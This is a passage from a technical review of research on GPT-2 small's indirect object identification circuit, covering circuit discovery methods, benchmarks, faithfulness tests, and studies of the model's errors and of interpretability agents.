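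Conmy soon helped develop an alternative to ACDC, his own algorithm. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied Nanda's formula to edges, an idea that grew out of a hackathon at the ARENA course. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores all the edges and keeps those with the largest absolute scores. They tested it against the circuits that researchers had found by hand for IOI, greater-than and completing Python documentation. EAP had the largest area under the ROC curve on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the other. On IOI, only six edges outside the reference circuit had absolute scores above 0.25.

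This is odd because EAP is supposed to approximate the patching that ACDC does exactly. Syed and colleagues tested the approximation on the Python task, which uses a much smaller model, and found that EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects. EAP agreed well with the circuits people had found despite estimating patching effects poorly, so high overlap with a reference circuit doesn't require accurate scores. They suggested running EAP first to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone on the Python task.

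EAP also can't use KL divergence, the metric that worked best for ACDC. Before any patching, KL divergence is at its minimum, where its gradient is zero, so EAP would give every edge a score of zero.

### Repairing the estimate

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) looked for cases where attribution patching misses something important. One such case was saturated attention, which they handled by recomputing the attention weights exactly with the new query or key and using the linear estimate only for what happens afterwards. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

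Estimates also fail when a component's effects cancel. Suppose a head raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the indirect effect is overestimated by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues address this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which requires a backward pass for every layer.

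The AtP* paper tested its improved version of attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One test used a single IOI prompt about Michael and Jessica in a bar, and another used 120 pairs of IOI prompts built from six names. The researchers measured the true effect of patching each component, rather than relying on the hand-found circuit, and counted how many forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, and the corrections improved on it further, though blocking layers helped less when they averaged over many prompts. In practice the estimates serve as a filter for deciding which components to patch. A false alarm adds one patching run, but finding a missed component could require testing every component.

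Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) addressed the problem of flat gradients in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Their method, EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients), blends the corrupted input into the clean one in steps and averages the gradient over those steps. In the invented example above, averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points from −0.4 to 6 gives an estimated drop of 3.11, close to the true 3.51. Five steps were also enough in the real experiments. Because the blended inputs differ from the clean one, KL divergence has a usable gradient.

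Hanna and colleagues also objected to the usual practice of scoring circuits by their overlap with hand-found ones. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. On the greater-than task, the equivalent figure was 51%. A circuit can contain nearly all the right heads and still fail if it lacks a connection they depend on. In a verb agreement task, for example, EAP missed the edge from the input to the first MLP, and its circuits were useless until they had 1,000 edges.

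IOI was a difficult case for the fast methods, EAP and EAP-IG, when circuits were judged by faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues scaled faithfulness so that 0 was GPT-2 small's performance on corrupted prompts (a logit difference of 0.03) and 1 was its performance on normal ones (3.80). Circuits found by real activation patching quickly passed 0.8, while those found by the fast methods using the logit difference levelled off at about 0.6. EAP-IG did no better than EAP on IOI, although it did better on several other tasks.

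### Scoring without a hand-made circuit

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of measurement into a public benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It includes IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Mueller and colleagues chose IOI because researchers had studied it so much. Their IOI set has 40,000 sentences, and a private test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public ones. The benchmark tests IOI on GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The larger models aren't better at the task; Llama answered 71% of the public test sentences correctly and GPT-2 small 92%.

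For each method, Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and compute the faithfulness of each:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) / (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

The empty circuit is the model with every component patched from the corrupted prompt. Two scores summarise the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best. If a circuit leaves out the negative name movers and reaches a faithfulness of 1.2, the extra 0.2 improves its CPR but worsens its CMD. The two scores separate finding what helps the model do the task from reproducing what the model actually does, two aims that ACDC's results had mixed together.

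Both scores can be computed without already knowing the circuit. But high faithfulness doesn't guarantee that a method has found the real mechanism, so Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to perform IOI through a circuit they had specified. Because they knew the correct circuit for that model, they could again score methods by the area under the ROC curve.

| Method | GPT-2 small (CMD) | Qwen (CMD) | Gemma (CMD) | Llama (CMD) | Model with known circuit (ROC area) |
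|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Activation patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

On GPT-2 small, where the IOI work began, the three methods score almost the same, so IOI on that model is no longer much help in choosing between them. Their scores differ clearly on Qwen. The strangest result is that real activation patching has the best score on GPT-2 small but does worse than random edges on the model with the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suspect that this is partly because they had to run it on fewer examples. It also tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands at once. EAP-IG did best on average across all tasks.

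A footnote in the MIB paper warns that testing on the same tasks can lead to hill-climbing on a narrow set of examples. The competition has continued anyway, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports good results on MIB from combining several methods and from filtering out components with unstable effects.

### IOI in the newest methods

All the patching methods described so far require a corrupted prompt, which someone has to design. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduce Spectral Circuit Analysis, which doesn't need one. The method averages the gradients of the model's weights over several paraphrases of each sentence, so that effects of the wording tend to cancel out. Within each layer, it then searches for the few directions that these gradients share across sentences, and ranks heads and MLP weights by how much they contribute to those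 directions. On GPT-2 small, all the heads in its top-ten lists for IOI belonged to the hand-found circuit. Like earlier scores, this one measures overlap with that circuit, and a top ten leaves most of the circuit's 26 heads untested. Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with the EAP family by intervening on the model across twelve tasks.

The difficulty of making corrupted prompts may also explain why IOI has lasted so long. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that this difficulty has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks for which matched prompts already exist. Their software, CircuitKIT, can build matched prompts from a user's own data. It offers thirteen discovery algorithms, including ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, and its introductory example runs EAP-IG on IOI.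 Six of the algorithms have been tested on several model families, while the other seven have so far been validated only on IOI in GPT-2.

Researchers also use IOI to study models other than transformers. Mamba is a recurrent model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of attending back to earlier words, so it has no attention heads like those Wang and colleagues found. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a 370-million-parameter Mamba solves IOI by shifting each name one position forward and doing the key operations in its 39th layer.

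## How reliable is the IOI circuit as a reference?

Researchers scored ACDC and its successors partly by how well they recovered the IOI circuit, which was found by hand, so mistakes in that circuit distort the scores. Wang and colleagues had already found that it was incomplete. Later studies have tested it on other models, on other sentences and on cases where GPT-2 small makes mistakes.

### Early checks

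In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing as a way to measure how well an explanation accounts for what a model does. This is the activation-swapping test that Redwood planned to require in REMIX. Suppose someone claims that a duplicate token head matters only because it signals where the repeated name first occurred. If the claim is right, the model should still answer "Mary" when the tester replaces the head's output with its output from a sentence that has the same layout but different names. The tester also gives the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out activations from other sentences chosen at random. If performance falls, the explanation is missing something.

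Variengien, one of the IOI paper's authors, applied causal scrubbing to the circuit and posted the results in the comments on the paper's companion essay. The first experiment left all the MLPs working normally, as the paper had, but kept only the circuit's attention heads intact, and only at the positions and through the inputs shown in its diagram. On average, 50% of the logit difference survived, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. In a stricter version, which kept only the direct connections between the circuit's heads, plus a few specified routes from the input text, 22% survived, with a standard deviation of 64 points. The unaltered model's logit difference varies less between sentences, with a standard deviation of about 40% of its average.

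Variengien was unsure how to interpret these numbers. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small does the task, but that many more paths matter and nobody has a short description of them.

Part of the drop from the paper's 87% to 50% comes from how each test disables the rest of the model. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured the same 26 heads in several ways. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.956 when they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, and 0.644 when they used outputs from individual three-name prompts. An average is a fairly neutral substitute, whereas an output from another sentence can bring in misleading information. The choice of corrupted prompt also matters. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, give IOI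 as an example, saying that swapping the two names can make different heads look necessary than changing the sentence template does. Their experiments are on computer-checked proofs, so they did not test this on IOI.

A peer reviewer also pointed out that the paper defined indirect object identification incorrectly. The circuit's rule certainly isn't the grammatical one. "Mary" is a sensible answer because John is unlikely to be giving himself a drink, and it stays sensible if an earlier sentence mentions Mary again. The same reviewer criticised the use of average logit differences. If a circuit's logit difference is 2 too high on one sentence and 2 too low on another, the average is correct even though the circuit is wrong about both. The conference's programme chairs asked Wang and colleagues to discuss limitations more critically and to change claims that the evidence did not support.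 The claim that IOI "requires logical reasoning" appears in the abstract on the conference's website but not in the abstract of the November 2022 version.

### Larger models and a second task

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the path patching on GPT-2 medium and found all the same kinds of heads, which suggests that the IOI circuit is a useful guide to more than GPT-2 small. The main difference was in the negative name movers, which attend to all the names in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 medium has one important negative head, which attends only to the second "John" and makes that answer less likely. This head had a larger effect on the logit difference than any other.

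Merullo and colleagues then tried a task that looks quite different. The prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must give the colour of one of them. Using path patching, they found that GPT-2 medium detects the repeated object, uses this to choose a colour, and copies the colour to the output. When they took the most important 2% of heads for each task, 25 of the 32 heads in the colour circuit, or 78%, were also in the IOI circuit. Not all circuits overlap this much with the IOI circuit. In GPT-2 small, the greater-than circuit shares only two heads with it.

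GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make this part of the model behave as it does in IOI, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads also changed as expected from the IOI circuit. This is strong evidence that the link between inhibition heads and name movers is a reusable mechanism. The researchers knew where to intervene because Wang and colleagues had described that link.

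*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) also provides some evidence from newer models, though it concerns directions in the activations and not particular heads. It covers three sizes of GPT-2 as well as LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. In each model, the researchers found a small set of directions that controls the answer, and reversing the activations along them made the model choose the wrong name almost every time. In GPT-2 small, removing these directions at the second "John" was enough to bring the choice between the names close to chance. In the other five models, removing the smallest sets had this effect only when it was done at both the second "John" and the last word. The IOI circuit detects the repetition at the first of these positions and produces the answer at the second, so the broad layout seems to carry over even if the individual heads don't.

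The number of heads a circuit needs depends heavily on the test. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports the effect of intervening on every combination of 14 heads in GPT-2 small, using 2,048 pairs of IOI prompts. Three heads were enough to reach the study's threshold of 0.9, while no pair got above 0.466. Wang and colleagues needed 26 heads because they also wanted to include the backup heads and every head that supplies the name movers with information.

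### Other sentences

Wang and colleagues had tested the full model, but not the circuit, on sentences that repeat both names. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested both the full GPT-2 small model and the circuit, using 200 prompts of each version. One version adds "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so that each name appears twice. Another mentions Mary a third time. A circuit that discards repeated names should fail on both versions.

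| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

When a prompt repeated both names, the circuit did much better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. Mean ablation leaves the circuit's duplicate token and induction heads active only at the second "John", so the circuit never receives the signal that "Mary" has been repeated too. In the full model, the S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit it attends mostly to "John", which helps the circuit avoid that name.

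Ordinary IOI sentences can't expose this problem, because they repeat only one name. It also affects how the S-inhibition heads come to attend to the second "John", a step the original paper left unexplained. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the same heads, with 92% and 85% of the edges in common with the original. They concluded that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That seems right for the list of heads, but the simple algorithm the heads are supposed to carry out doesn't explain how the full model handles these sentences.

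In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote seven versions of IOI that differed in the number of people, the grammar (such as active or passive) or the kind of name (such as single letters instead of first names). They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each version, keeping the top 5% of edges, and then tested whether circuits found on one version stayed faithful on another.

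| Model | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Only 3 of the 21 pairs transferred in both directions, and none of those were in GPT-2 small. But an algorithm found these circuits, so the result doesn't directly test the 26 heads. Earlier work had found that EAP-IG did not reliably find faithful IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, so some of the failures may come from the method. A transfer also counted as a failure whenever the loss exceeded the expected noise, even if the circuit still explained a good deal.

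Rai and colleagues also showed why a high faithfulness score can't establish whether a task has a single mechanism. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and ran EAP-IG on the mixture in the Llama model. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. A circuit found on either task alone did badly on the other. So the combined circuit was faithful to both tasks because it contained parts of two mechanisms.

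Something similar may have happened with the original IOI prompts. In a companion essay, Wang and colleagues suspected that each template used a slightly different circuit and that their averages hid this. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by finding the signals from earlier components that cause a head to attend to a particular word. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups, depending on whether the right name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the split followed the wording of the template instead.

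The name mover 9.9 copies the answer in both of GPT-2 small's groups, but finds it differently in each. When the right name comes second, four heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 uses that mark to find it. When the right name comes first, 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Another language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues consider them suggestive, not conclusive. The division into two groups doesn't depend on those descriptions. Because Wang and colleagues used equal numbers of both name orders, this division means the published circuit averages over at least two ways of finding the answer.

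### The model's mistakes

A good explanation of GPT-2 small should also predict when it gets the answer wrong. Mistakes are rare in IOI, so they barely affect an average score. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 study of circuit evaluation, found 884 mistakes in 100,000 test sentences and checked whether several circuits made the same ones. These are the results with mean ablation:

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agrees when the model is right | Agrees when the model is wrong |
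|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-found, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |

The hand-found circuit gives the right name on about 85% of the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong. The model's mistakes tend to be narrow, so a small disturbance could change the answer. But when the researchers compared mistakes with equally narrow correct answers, a gap in agreement remained for every IOI circuit in the table. Using outputs from three-name prompts instead of averages raised the hand-found circuit's agreement with the model on mistakes to 40.6%, but lowered its agreement on correct answers to 91.2%. Part of the apparent improvement therefore came from the circuit becoming less accurate overall.

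To find out what the circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues searched for heads that would make it reproduce the model's mistakes. They restored heads at particular word positions, 63 additions in all, and tested the result on 26,000 new sentences. The share of mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced at most 41.3% of the mistakes. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%.

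The largest influence missing from the published circuit was the object being given. In one example, John gives someone a bone. Giving the added heads information from the word "snack" instead of from the object restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes. The object seems to change what the S-inhibition heads pass on, and the name movers then copy the wrong name. One of the IOI authors guessed in 2022 that objects might matter, because a dog is also a plausible recipient of a bone.

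These findings weaken the case for treating the 26 heads as a complete reference. But IOI is still useful, because Zhang and colleagues could add heads to a published circuit and trace the mistakes through parts whose roles researchers had already studied. They recommend that future studies report agreement on correct and incorrect answers separately, a check that applies to any circuit.

In a second study of mistakes, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) searched layer 8 of GPT-2 small for features that were more active when the model failed at IOI. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary (here 24,576), in the hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. The feature most strongly linked to failure was labelled "cryptographic keys",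 and it was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object and on 19 of the other 255.

These results don't establish that the model confuses door keys with encryption keys. When the researchers switched the feature off, accuracy on the 45 prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. The raw activations predicted failures as well as the top 100 features did. When the researchers generated new prompts with other random seeds, the model still failed on "the keys" at least 75% of the time, but a different feature ranked first in each of the four new runs.

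GPT-2 small's overall accuracy was 79.7% in this study and 99.3% in the original paper, but the two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the right name scored higher than the wrong one. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model continue the sentence and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. A model that outputs "the" fails their test even if it scores "Mary" far above "John". That could also explain the trouble with keys, since "the keys to the" is a very common phrase. If so, many of these failures are weak evidence about the IOI circuit, which explains only the choice between the two names.

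Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose IOI because the right answer is a single word, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and earlier work gave them findings to compare with their own. The main run took about twenty minutes on a laptop, so they could run the extra checks that ruled out their first explanation.

### Models that already know the answer

By 2026, researchers were testing whether AI agents could explain what each component of a circuit does, which ACDC leaves to people. An obvious test is to give an agent a circuit that people have already explained and see whether it reaches the same conclusions. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, ran this test on six published analyses, including IOI in GPT-2 small. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, proposed hypotheses about each component and ran experiments to test them. They then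 used GPT-5 to judge whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones.

The agent's results were competitive, but both models could already describe the IOI circuit without experiments or web access. Claude's answer credited Wang and colleagues and correctly listed the main name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads, but included two extra heads among the duplicate token heads. GPT-5's answer credited the circuit to Anthropic and included an S-inhibition head, 7.6, that isn't in the published circuit.

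This kind of recall is hard to spot. Claude never said during the analysis that it recognised the task. Most of its explanations used different terms from the paper's and didn't exactly match the published account, so they looked like the result of real investigation. One explanation called head 9.9 a "name mover", but it came from a simpler system that gave Claude all the experimental results at once. Even without recall, a capable model can guess much of the answer from the task alone. For example, Claude didn't recognise the published circuit for tracking which object is in which box, but it described a broadly similar algorithm.

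To see how much the Claude agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed randomly shuffled values into the results. Accuracy on IOI fell sharply once the shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone can't explain the agent's performance. With less noise, accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because the agent filled the gaps from memory or because the real pattern was still visible.

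Haklay and colleagues propose a way to test groupings of heads without a published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should change the model's predictions very little. They swapped the weights that determine where each head attends, and separately those that determine what it writes. They scored each grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. Random groupings of the IOI heads averaged −0.28, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and the groups from the original paper scored 0.21. The method can't be used to check whether a written description of a group is correct, and Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept. But it gives independent support to the classes Wang and colleagues worked out by hand.

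The circuit's fame is less of a problem for methods that use only a model's weights and activations, since they can't draw on published descriptions of the circuit. An old and public circuit can even be an advantage for these methods. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which studies why models seem to repair themselves after researchers disable a component, first tested its theory on one family of tasks, with components its authors had picked. They then tested it on IOI, where they couldn't choose a case to suit the theory because other researchers had already settled the model, the task and the role of each head.
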